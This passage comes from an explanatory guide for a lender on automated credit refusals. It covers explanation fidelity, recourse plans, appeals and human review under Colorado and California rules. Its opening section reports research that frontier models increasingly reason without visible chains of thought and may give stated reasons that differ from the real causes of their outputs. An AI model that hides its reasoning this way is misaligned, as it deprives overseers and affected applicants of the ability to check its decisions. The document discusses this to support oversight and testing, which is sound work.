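The problem is harder when a language model reads the application itself, recommends a refusal and gives its reasons. The model generates these reasons too, and they may not be what caused its recommendation. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers have used these steps as a partial view of how the model got there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still treated it as reassuring that models had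 little control over what this text showed.

The view has since become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), states that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to training as part of the cause. Better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and later training can give it more control over what it does write. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according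 to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not intentional.

These studies concern AI agents and hard problems, not loan files. Assessing a loan file is probably easier, so a model needs written reasoning even less.

The lender can test stated reasons the way it tests fidelity, by changing the inputs, but it has to repeat each run because the answers vary. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs and gives the applicant's short time in their job as the reason. The lender changes that time from 18 months to 60, and the model still recommends refusal in 17 of 20 runs. The change made no detectable difference, but another factor might have been enough for a refusal on its own, so the lender should also change the factors in combination. If changing the postcode, which the explanation didn't mention, then cuts the refusals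 to 6 in 20, the explanation left out a real cause.

For a language model, the specification should therefore ask for records that someone else can check:

- the exact instructions and documents that the model received;
- the model's version and settings;
- every source it looked up, as it stood at the time;
- every tool it used and every action it took, with the results;
- its full output, and what staff did with it;
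- the results of repeated runs with changed inputs.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also defines monitoring broadly, in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. The lender can keep the stated reasons too, because they may help it decide what to test, but it should not copy them into a refusal letter.

### Should the lender use an interpretable model instead?

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if the model were simple enough to read. Rudin, as summarised by Pratama and Tseng, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret directly, because after-the-fact explanations are unreliable. The lender's example supports this, because anyone who can see the formula can calculate the exact points lost without SHAP, LIME or a resubmission.

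The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, and Pratama and Tseng's results show that these mistakes would harm borrowers who repay. Logistic regression, a standard interpretable model, wrongly flagged 570 of the 5,095 test borrowers who repaid as likely to default, while the combined model flagged 40. Logistic regression also missed 473 of the 1,422 actual defaults, compared with 364 for the combined model. An applicant would rather be approved, even with an imperfect explanation, than be refused by mistake and told exactly why.

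That comparison is not conclusive, because logistic regression is about the simplest model available. Pratama and Tseng did not test other interpretable models, such as generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input and could narrow the gap. Extra complexity can also bring very little benefit. The combined model caught only six more defaults than a random forest, which is a much more ordinary model, though people can't easily interpret it.

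Even with an interpretable model, the lender would still have to run the test with planted errors. Interpretability can settle whether an explanation matches the model, but Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

Before renewing its contract, the lender should ask the provider to run a good interpretable model on the same past applications and compare how many reliable borrowers each model would have refused. If the numbers are close, it should choose the interpretable one.

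## Working out what a refused person could change

An accurate reason for a refusal can still be bad advice. The lender's letter to the applicant with a score of 396 lists time in the job first, because the applicant has 18 months, compared with 50 for someone who only just passed. The applicant will probably decide to stay in the job and reapply later. But even at the 60-month cap, with nothing else changed, the score would be 560 − 180 + 120 − 20 = 480, and the lender would refuse again.

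The explanation specification covers the reasons for a refusal, but not what the applicant should do next. An applicant might, for example, extend a mortgage from 10 to 20 years (*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, 2026). The playbook needs a separate calculation to find an action that would reverse the refusal.

### Recourse as a calculation

The calculation is:

minimise cost(a) over all feasible changes a, subject to score(x + a) ≥ pass mark

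Here x is the applicant's current file, and a is a set of changes to it. The cost function measures the effort the changes take, in money, time or both. The constraints rule out changes that nobody could make, or that this person couldn't.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) traces the original method to Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed searching for the smallest set of changes that would alter the decision. Those changes may be impossible, such as becoming younger or erasing a missed payment. In 2019 Ustun and colleagues restated the problem in terms of practical costs and actions people can take.

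Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, list the usual constraints. Some inputs can't change, some can move in only one direction, and some must be whole numbers. Others move together, as when two more years of account history also make a person two years older. The lender's three inputs have these constraints:

| Input | What the applicant can do | Side effects |
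|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | Lower it by paying off debt | Closing a card raises it, because the total limit falls |
| Time in current job | Wait; it rises by one each month, up to 60 | Changing jobs resets it to zero |
| Missed payments in the past year | Wait until each is a year old; have a false one corrected | None |

Karimi and colleagues made such side effects central by treating recourse as a causal problem. A counterfactual edits entries in a person's file, but a single action by that person may change several entries at once. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes the result as a shift from finding the nearest counterfactual to finding the intervention that works with the least effort.

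If the applicant takes a better-paid job to clear the card debt faster, the months in the current job reset to zero, which lowers the score by 36 points. Cutting utilisation to 25% would then bring the score to only 465, and the applicant would have to cut it to 13% to pass. Software that treats the inputs as independent would not account for this.

### The applicant's options

Assume that the applicant's card limits total $10,000, so that 60% utilisation means $6,000 of debt.

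| Plan | Cost | Score | Pass mark 500 | Pass mark 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut utilisation to 25% | Pay off $3,500 | 501 | Pass | Fail |
| Cut utilisation to 18% | Pay off $4,200 | 522 | Pass | Pass |
| Wait a year with no missed payment, cut to 40% | Pay off $2,000, wait 12 months | 500 | Pass | Fail |
| Wait a year with no missed payment, cut to 33% | Pay off $2,700, wait 12 months | 521 | Pass | Pass |
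| Longer time in the job alone | Wait 42 months | 480 | Fail | Fail |

The last row changes only one input, as a simple counterfactual would. In reality, the missed payment would also drop out of the record during those 42 months. If the person missed no other payments, the score would then be exactly 500, with no margin.

The cost function determines which of the plans that pass at 500 is best. Cutting utilisation to 25% takes $1,500 more than waiting a year and cutting it to 40%. An applicant who would pay more than $125 to avoid each month of waiting is better off with the faster plan. A lender that prints only one plan makes this choice for the applicant without knowing how much they would pay to avoid the wait.

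### What people can and will do

Researchers have mostly assumed that people prefer the smallest change. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the cost functions behind this assumption, either computationally or with people.

One experiment, reported in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024), did test the assumption on 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their own details for a hypothetical loan, learned two weeks later that they had been refused, and rated five plans each. The size of the change in a plan had no relation to whether they found it a reasonable explanation for the refusal. Their willingness to carry out a plan fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Very small changes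 also made some people doubt the refusal itself. One participant, whose plan was to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, rejected the explanation with the comment "Almost same".

No real loan was at stake, and the plans included things like working hours and using LinkedIn, so the results may not apply to paying off debt. In a later experiment with 534 people, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2026) found that those who initially rejected the decision considered the advice less reasonable and less feasible. An applicant who believes the reported missed payment is false will probably not be receptive to a plan that accepts it as true.

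A single plan can also be wrong for someone's circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports experiments in which participants acted as career counsellors and chose courses for students whom an employer had refused an internship. Some refusal letters listed the main reasons, and others prescribed specific improvements. Both kinds led to similar success when the students reapplied. But when the course timetable, which the algorithm did not account for, made the prescribed courses slow to complete, participants with the list of reasons got students accepted sooner. Offering two sets of improvements raised the success rate, but when the timetable caused delays, students were still accepted later than with the list. Participants nevertheless liked the list of reasons least.

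This is a good argument for putting both the reasons and at least two plans in the letter, although the experiments did not test that combination. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators judged plans for simulated users with stated preferences. They found 60% of the plans reasonable when the method allowed for uncertainty about how hard each user would find each change, compared with 33% for an earlier method. The lender can also ask applicants what they could change. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" changes on the model, which would suit an applicant who knows that a bonus is due in March.

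### People with no recourse

Sometimes a refused person can do nothing to get approved. Kothari and colleagues construct an example with two inputs: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Each can change from no to yes, but not back. The most accurate model refuses the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, although 15 of them would have repaid. None of the 42 can change the result, because neither answer can return to no.

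To prove that a person has no recourse, the lender has to list every version of the file that the person could reach and run the model on each. If any version passes, the person has recourse. If all of them fail, the person has no recourse provided the list is complete; otherwise, the answer is unknown. Many programs that generate recourse advice can't distinguish "no recourse" from "unknown", because they stop searching early or suggest impossible changes.

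The lender can work this out without the formula. Over the next year, the applicant with a score of 396 could have any whole-number utilisation from 0% to 60% at any of 13 monthly dates. That makes 793 possible files to query, or about 9.5 million queries a year if each of the 12,000 refusals needs as many. If the provider guarantees that lower utilisation, a longer time in the job and fewer missed payments never reduce the score, the lender needs only one query per applicant, for the best file that applicant could reach. For this applicant, that file has 0% utilisation, 30 months in the job and no missed payments, and it scores 620.

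Someone with three months in the job and five missed payments would score only 466 even if they paid off every card today. After a year with no new missed payments, 30% utilisation would be enough to pass. The letter should tell this person that nothing they can do would let them pass now, but that they could pass in a year.

The lender should get the provider's guarantee in writing, because real models can count an improvement in someone's finances against them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes an applicant with 99% utilisation whom a model would approve if they lowered it to 66%, but not if they lowered it to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only if they earned at least 581 less.

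Cheon and colleagues also measured how often refused people have no recourse. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, a logistic regression model refused 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could pass by changing one input, 36.8% had to change two or more, and 22.2% had no recourse. With XGBoost, a more complex model, 53.1% of those refused had no recourse. A more complex model doesn't always leave more people without recourse. On another dataset, 15.6% of those refused by logistic regression had none, compared with 0.2% of those refused by a random forest. These figures count only constraints that apply to everyone, so they leave out people who can't afford the change.

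A list of reasons for a refusal often doesn't show what the person could change to reverse it. In the logistic regression test, 77.3% of SHAP explanations listed no input that could change the result on its own. Much of this was unavoidable, since 59% of the people had no such input. But among the 41% whom one change could help, SHAP explanations listed a helpful input for only slightly more than half. Removing inputs that nobody can change reduced the 77.3% only to 70.3%.

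Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse and notifying developers or regulators. Notifying them is a good idea, but the lender must still give the reasons the law requires, and the refused person may still want to dispute the facts. The lender should leave out advice on what to change and say plainly that it found no change that would lead to approval.

### When the rules change before the applicant returns

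Paying off $3,500 takes time, and the lender may change its rules meanwhile. If the pass mark rises to 520, the applicant who cut utilisation to 25% fails with 501. If the repayment takes six months, the extra time in the job adds 12 points, but the total of 513 is still too low. Cutting utilisation to 18% gives 522, which passes.

A model update can have the same effect with the pass mark unchanged. Suppose a new version deducts 40 points for a missed payment instead of 20. The applicant would then score 481 at 25% utilisation, which is a refusal, and 502 at 18%. At 18%, the applicant would pass after either change alone, but not after both, because 502 is below the raised pass mark of 520.

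Advice can also fail if many people follow it and the lender can make only a limited number of loans. Suppose the lender has money for 28,000 loans a year, and next year 3,000 formerly refused applicants return with scores of 500 or 501, on top of the usual 40,000 applications. Now 31,000 people reach the pass mark of 500, so the lender has to raise it and turn away the 3,000 with the lowest scores. Most of them will be people who followed the advice, because they were aiming for the old pass mark. A lender that approves everyone who scores at least 500 doesn't have this problem, so the playbook should state whether the number of loans is limited.

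Ceccon and colleagues simulated this kind of competition over repeated rounds. When the advice was based on the most recent pass mark, only about 40% of the people who followed it and reapplied were accepted. Their method, which learns how people respond to advice and sets a higher target accordingly, could raise that share to about 95%. However, fewer people managed to follow the advice, and fewer still when it had to remain valid for five rounds instead of one. A fixed safety margin also improved reliability, but less efficiently. The simulation realistically allowed applicants to become discouraged and drop out, but the rates were assumed.

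Jabbari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, using several datasets, including credit data. Advice aimed at the old pass mark took effort to follow but did not significantly improve people's chances over doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On an income dataset, letting people make larger changes raised the share accepted from 9.6% to 51.4% and average effort from 0.05 to 1.11 on the study's scale. A single target for everyone achieved about the same acceptance rate with an effort of 0.61, so a lender probably doesn't need a personal target for each applicant.

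Jabbari also tested giving advice only to people chosen to produce the most acceptances for the least effort. On another income dataset, 83.9% of eligible men but only 66.7% of eligible women received a recommendation, and the men's chances of acceptance rose about twice as much as the women's. The lender should therefore not limit advice to the people most likely to succeed.

Some of the shortage comes from how places are spread across lenders. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, matched 200 refused people with 15 simulated lenders that had 200 places between them. They compared the result with an ideal in which everyone could use the lender whose requirements were easiest for them. The best possible matching achieved 84.1% of the ideal benefit on credit data and 83.2% on criminal-justice data. Modest shifts of places between lenders raised this to 94.8% and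 93.1%. These percentages measure benefit, which falls as effort rises, and don't show how many people's plans failed. The method also needs a central planner, which consumer lending doesn't have, but a single lender can still tell refused applicants that another lender may be easier to satisfy.

### Gaming the model or becoming a better borrower

The applicant can reach 25% utilisation by paying off $3,500 of the $6,000 balance, or by persuading the card company to raise the limits from $10,000 to $24,000. Either change gives a score of 501, but the second does not reduce the debt.

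According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), most methods test only whether a change alters the prediction. If many people improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the model becomes less accurate and its developer has to redesign it. Earlier advice then stops working, even for people who actually paid off their debts. Freiesleben and colleagues consider recourse successful when it changes both the decision and the underlying facts, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it.

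Secrecy is the usual defence against gaming, but it also leaves honest applicants without guidance. The lender can state its advice as an amount of debt at the applicant's present limits, and check at reapplication whether the debt or the limit changed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) notes that outcomes may be observable both before and after a person acts. Here the lender sees a score both times, but it can observe repayment only after it approves the loan. It can then compare how well borrowers who raised their limits repay with how well those who paid off debt do. If the first group defaults more often, the provider should add total debt to the model.

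### Promise, margin or silence

A promise would serve applicants best. Huang and Grote describe one defence of recourse, which holds that people can plan their lives only if institutions behave predictably, and an applicant who pays off $3,500 relying on the lender's promise has a fair claim to the loan. But if the pass mark rises because people with scores from 500 to 519 default too often, the promise obliges the lender to make loans it now expects to go badly. If one in ten refused applicants followed the advice, that could mean up to 1,200 such loans a year. If the number of loans is limited, keeping the promise would also displace applicants with higher scores.

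Saying nothing avoids these drawbacks and keeps the provider's formula private, but applicants will still act on the letter. This applicant, for example, would wait until they had been in the job longer.

The lender should normally give advice with a margin and an expiry date. The margin costs this applicant $700 more than the cheapest immediate plan, which is much less than the cost of paying off $3,500 and being refused again. The letter could read:

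> If you apply again within 15 months, our current scoring would approve you in either of these cases:
>
> - you owe no more than $1,800 on your cards; or
> - you have waited at least 12 months and owe no more than $3,300 on your cards.
>
> Both assume that you keep the same job and card limits, that you miss no more payments, and that nothing else in your file gets worse. They allow for a small rise in our pass mark, but we cannot promise approval. We will write to you if a change in our rules means that either plan would no longer work.

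The condition about the job is essential. An applicant who cut utilisation to 18% and then changed employer would score only 486.

### Entries for the playbook

| Entry | The lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Who gets advice | Every refused applicant for whom the search finds a plan that takes 12 months or less |
| What can change | A list of inputs with their limits and side effects, checked with each new model version |
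| Choice of plans | At least two, one faster and one cheaper; applicants may test three ideas of their own |
| Method | Resubmit the complete file as it would look on the date of reapplication |
| Margin | 20 points, reviewed yearly against actual changes in the model and pass mark |
| Expiry | 15 months after the letter |
| Commitment | No promise of approval; the letter states every condition |
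| Change of rules | Rerun all live plans, up to 15,000, and warn people before the change takes effect |
| No plan found | Say whether the search was complete; give the earliest date on which a plan might work; explain how to correct the file or appeal; report the number of cases to the provider |
| Gaming | State debts in dollars; compare repayment by people who paid off debt and people who raised their limits |
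| Measure of success | Share of people approved among those who carried out a plan and reapplied in time; below 80%, the lender raises the margin |
| Owner | Head of lending |

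## Handling corrections, appeals and human review

Advice on what to change is useful only if the lender's file is accurate. Suppose the file for the applicant who scored 396 shows $6,000 of card debt, but $4,000 of that is a balance they cleared in the spring. They owe only $2,000, so their true utilisation is 20% and their correct score is 560 − 60 + 36 − 20 = 516, which is a pass.

In its sample letter, the lender tells the applicant to owe no more than $1,800. If they pay off $200 and reapply, the file will show $5,800 and the score will be 402. If they pay off everything they owe, the file will still show $4,000 and the score will be 456. Since repayment can't get the applicant a loan, the lender has to correct the file and withdraw the refusal.

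### Sorting comes first

The lender therefore has to work out what an objection is about before anyone answers it.

| What the applicant writes | Ground | Route |
|---|---|---|
| "I owe $2,000, not $6,000" | Wrong data | Correct the file and rescore it |
| "My employer was taken over six months ago, but I've worked there for nine years" | The record is accurate but misleading | Human review of the new evidence |
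| "I sent the same details last week and you approved me" | Possible system fault | Technical check with the provider, then a new decision |
| "Time in the job shouldn't count at all" | Objection to the rule | Reply with reasons; pass to the evaluators |
| "What do I have to do to get a loan?" | No challenge so far | Confirm the data, then give advice |

The second case can matter as much as the first. That applicant, with 30% utilisation and no missed payments, scores 482 with six months in the job but would score 590 with nine years, which the formula counts as 60 months.

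A trained staff member should choose the route, because a form that makes people pick between "correction" and "appeal" penalises anyone who picks the wrong one. When an objection has several grounds, staff should check the data first, because rescoring a file takes minutes and a reviewer who starts from a wrong file will waste an hour. If only the missed payment is false, for example, the corrected score is 416. The case then goes to human review, and the lender has to recalculate its advice from the corrected file.

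### What an explanation can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues argue formally that common explanation methods can't prove an error in a person's own case. A lender wants to approve an applicant if p(x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the real probability that someone with that data repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. In practice, it approves the applicant if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. A decision is open to challenge if the two rules give different answers.

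Counterfactuals and LIME describe how p̂ behaves around x̃. They contain no information about p or x, so a person has to get some elsewhere. One source is common sense, such as the belief that more card debt should never help an applicant. Suppose a faulty model scored an applicant 396 at 60% utilisation but would have scored them 510 at 70%. At least one of the scores must be wrong, but it could be the 510, so the applicant still can't show that the refusal was a mistake.

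Huang and Grote similarly call counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. In the lender's example, whether applicants notice an error depends largely on luck. If they are told that 25% utilisation would have been enough, an applicant who knows that theirs is 20% will probably realise that something is wrong. An applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment could get the same advice and not notice the error.

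The argument is correct about what the methods produce, but a letter can contain more than that. The lender's letter lists the values on file, so the applicant can compare x̃ with x using their own card statement. Counterfactuals also help in a dispute about data. Once the card statement has proved that the entry is false, resubmitting the file at 20% proves that the error changed the result.

Of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues would accept as grounds for reversal, evidence of wrong data is the easiest for an applicant to obtain. An applicant can also point to overlooked facts, such as the nine years with the same employer, if the lender agrees to look at them. Only the provider can produce the third kind, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and it is a weaker reason to reverse a refusal. If six of ten equally accurate models would approve someone,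 the lender has little basis for refusing, but if one favourable model were enough, the lender would have to accept more risk than it chose. Disagreement between models should send the case to a human reviewer.

### Evidentiary rights and the court cases

Stewart proposes evidentiary rights, which would let affected people obtain the evidence they need to test a decision before going to court. The main one, "counterfactual interrogation", would let them submit changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing the model's internals.

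In a 2023 case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its hiring software rejected older applicants. Stewart attributes the settlement to patterns visible across many applicants' outcomes. The commission's complaint also describes a simpler test, in which a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

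Stewart contrasts this with *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool with secret weights that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of the score, partly because Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire behind it, although he couldn't test how those answers affected the score.

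Claimants in six cases against online platforms had full access to evidence about the algorithm but lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for much of what users post. The other 45 resolved cases with full access all succeeded. Stewart describes two gates, one for obtaining evidence and one for having a claim that the law recognises. Cases without access to evidence were more often still unresolved (17 of 28) than cases with access (31 of 140).

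These figures are weak evidence about ordinary objections to a lender. A case counted as a success only if it produced a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000, so a corrected refusal for a small loan would not be counted. The better argument for evidentiary rights is that they are cheap and, as Stewart notes, reveal faults that the organisation would otherwise miss.

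Queries can also reveal the model, because anyone who sees the lender's score before and after changing each of the three inputs can work out the whole formula. The lender can reduce this risk by answering only "pass" or "fail" and limiting each person to a few queries, as Huang and Grote suggest. For high-risk uses, Stewart would route queries through licensed representatives.

### Colorado: access and correction

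The Attorney General's rules set out how Colorado's rights to correction and human review work in practice. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, the rules were meant to give consumers an effective way to use their rights without undue burden.

The August draft by the Colorado Department of Law covers the whole process. The deployer must offer at least two ways to submit a request, accept requests at any hour and assign someone who can process them to monitor each channel. It may not require people to open a new account or charge them for an identity check. If a person asks for their data, the deployer must provide every specific item used in the decision, with any internal codes explained.

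For corrections, the draft has these rules:

- The deployer may ask for documents only if it needs them, and must explain why.
- If the data came from someone else and the deployer has nothing to support it, the person's word is enough to establish that it is wrong.
- The deployer corrects the data in its own systems and, if the person asks for reconsideration, makes the decision again and sends them the result.
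- Where possible, it suspends the adverse outcome in the meantime.
- It reports what it has done within 45 days. If it refuses to act, it must give its grounds and explain how to appeal.

The rule about the person's word would probably not settle the dispute over the $4,000 balance, because the lender has a credit report that supports its figure and could reasonably ask for a card statement. The bar on correcting scores, which Zweifel-Keegan notes also covers predictions and opinions, matters less than it seems because the applicant can still correct the inputs. They can't demand that the lender change the score from 396 to 516, but they can have the 60% input changed to 20%, which produces the new score.

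The October revision added a duty that applies when another company holds the relevant data. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that deployers would have only 15 days to list every third party that holds it, what data each one has and how people can exercise their rights with it. The Chamber wants deployers to have 45 days and to have to name only their direct supplier. The objection to tracing every upstream source is reasonable, but a lender knows which credit bureau it paid and can name it the same day.

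### Colorado: what makes a human review meaningful

Under the August draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. The reviewer needs training in the subject, in accurate and objective decision-making, and in the information the system considered. Managers may not steer the result or retaliate. The review may not use automated decision-making technology.

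A review counts as meaningful only if it could change the outcome, so the reviewer has to choose the right kind of review. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's system recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but investigations had cleared the tenant. Auditing the software would not help, because the software would still lack that fact, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In another example, the data is correct and the tenant has a perfect record, which suggests that the system is faulty. The deployer must then fix the system and decide again, or have a person decide from the evidence alone.

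The example closest to the lender's business is much weaker. In it, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, the reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and no further review is necessary. A lender that copied this example would confirm the refusal at 396, because the software worked, although it had the wrong balance. The lender's playbook should therefore forbid reviewers from confirming any refusal before they check the inputs against the applicant's documents.

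The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, this depends on the kind of review, the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, the deployer's size, the cost, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. A refused personal loan would seldom meet that test. Still, the lender would struggle to show that reviews were unreasonable if 600 of its 12,000 refused applicants asked for one each year and each took 90 minutes, because the total would be 900 hours, or about half of one full-time job.

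The deployer must confirm receipt of a request within 10 days and answer it within 45. The answer must state the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence. The file must show the reviewer's identity, authority and training, when they worked on the case, what evidence they had, and what they decided and why.

### The argument over the rules, and the adopted text

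Businesses objected that the rules go beyond the act. Crenshaw argues that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision and asks for at least twelve months after publication before any duties start. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also raised possible conflicts with existing laws. In comments filed in July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the deciding factor is whether a person can override the system, even if that person often agrees with it.

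A high rate of confirmed refusals can result from careful review or from no real review. If 95% of refusals are correct, a good reviewer will confirm about 95% of a random sample, but a reviewer who never reads the file will confirm them all. An organisation chart doesn't show which is happening. One practical answer, from Thornhill's comment on Contestability, is to record during the review what the reviewer considered. Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while the review is under way. EPIC, which filed comments with two other consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step despite the loopholes it saw for deployers.

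The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, as Staney reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a newsletter for recruiters. The limits of 10 and 45 days remain, as does the ban on AI assistance in the review. A request for more information about the system now has a 15-day limit. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. The lender should still have its procedure ready for 1 January 2027, because the suspension could end at two weeks' notice.

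The adopted rules also change when the duties apply. Crenshaw wanted to remove the October draft's condition that the outcome match the system's output, since it would apply to a careful reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion. The adopted text, as quoted by Staney, requires only that the deployer reviewed the output before or during the decision. Evidence that can rebut the presumption includes an independent review, a decision against the output, and proof that the decision-maker had enough time, authority and expertise. The Chamber seems to have succeeded in getting the condition removed, but the replacement covers more decisions.

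### California's alternative

California requires a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception covers systems used in hiring or admission decisions solely to assess someone's ability to perform, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Zweifel-Keegan considers California's requirement stronger than Colorado's right to review, which depends on whether review is commercially reasonable.

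Colorado's correction route is stronger than California's. California's privacy statute gives people a general right to correct their data, but its rules on automated decisions don't connect that right to a new decision, so an applicant could get a wrong file corrected and still be refused. The lender should use one procedure everywhere, combining Colorado's rule that a correction leads to a new decision with California's unconditional appeal. The lender's loan applications are largely exempt in California, but running two procedures would cost more than running one.

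### The playbook, step by step

The deadlines below are the lender's own, and are shorter than the legal limits where Colorado sets one.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Head of lending | 30 days after a complete application | Letter and proof of delivery | Test readers can't find out how to object |
| Intake | Complaints manager | Confirm within 2 working days | Objection in the applicant's words, with the date | Phone objections missing from the log |
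| Sorting | Complaints manager | 3 working days | Grounds, route and who chose it | Data errors answered with advice to repay debt |
| Interim protection | Head of lending | Same day as sorting | What the lender paused, and until when | Applicant loses an offer during the review |
| Data correction | Data manager | 10 working days | Old value, new value, proof, new score | Same false entry in the next application |
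| Human review | Head of underwriting | 30 days after the request | Reviewer, evidence, time spent | Reviewers miss planted errors |
| Decision with reasons | The reviewer | 5 days after the review | Letter that answers each ground | Identical wording in unrelated cases |
| Remedy | Head of lending | 5 working days | Offer made, supplier told | Reversed refusal but no loan offer |
| Search for others | Head of model risk | 30 days after a confirmed error | Search rule, files checked, results | A second person reports the same error |
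| Feedback | Head of model risk | Monthly; at once if ten or more people are affected | Entry in the risk register | Confirmed error with no entry |

Interim protection is limited for someone refused a loan, because suspending the refusal doesn't give them the money. The lender can keep the application open, hold the interest rate and avoid running another credit check. For a tenant, or someone whose benefits are about to stop, suspending the decision may be the most important step in the table.

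The review also needs standards. Without them, a reviewer can decide anything, as in Stewart's forums without standards. The lender could tell reviewers to reverse a refusal if the corrected file passes, or if documents show that a recorded value misrepresents the applicant and a fair value would pass. The lender should rescore the file during the correction step, before the human review begins, so that the reviewer can work without the system.

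A remedy should put the applicant where they would have been without the error. If interest rates rose from 9% to 10% during the review, a three-year loan of $10,000 at the new rate would cost about $168 more. The lender made the wrong decision, so it should offer the old rate. It should also tell the credit bureau about the cleared balance.

Colorado's procedure deals with the person who asks, so the lender has to search for others affected by the same error itself. Suppose the card company failed to report cleared balances for two months. The lender finds 140 refused applicants with a card from that company, asks for updated balances and rescores the files. If 22 now pass, it writes to all of them with an offer, without waiting for them to object.

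### How many people appeal?

Few people appeal, even when appeals usually succeed. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for older and disabled Americans. They denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to KFF, a US health policy organisation. People appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those. The figures do not show which denials involved AI. A 2023 lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care for Medicare Advantage patients. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

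Appeals overturned about 10% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million unchallenged denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unchallenged denials is probably lower than the 82% reversal rate on appeal, but the appeals data isn't enough to estimate how much lower. Some denials were reversed because a doctor sent a missing document, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first decision was careless.

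Appeal rates vary a great deal between systems, and a lower rate doesn't show that a system makes fewer mistakes. For plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that people appealed.

### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could decide without human involvement that someone had committed fraud. It applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. One rule spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter, so someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden income.

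The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using once their benefits ended. The system could find people guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found about 93% did not involve fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

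People could appeal throughout, but many did not know about the accusation until the money was gone. An official watching the number of appeals would have seen thousands of people who apparently accepted the finding. A random check of just five cases would almost certainly have exposed the problem. With an error rate of 93%, the chance of all five being correct is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000.

### What to measure instead

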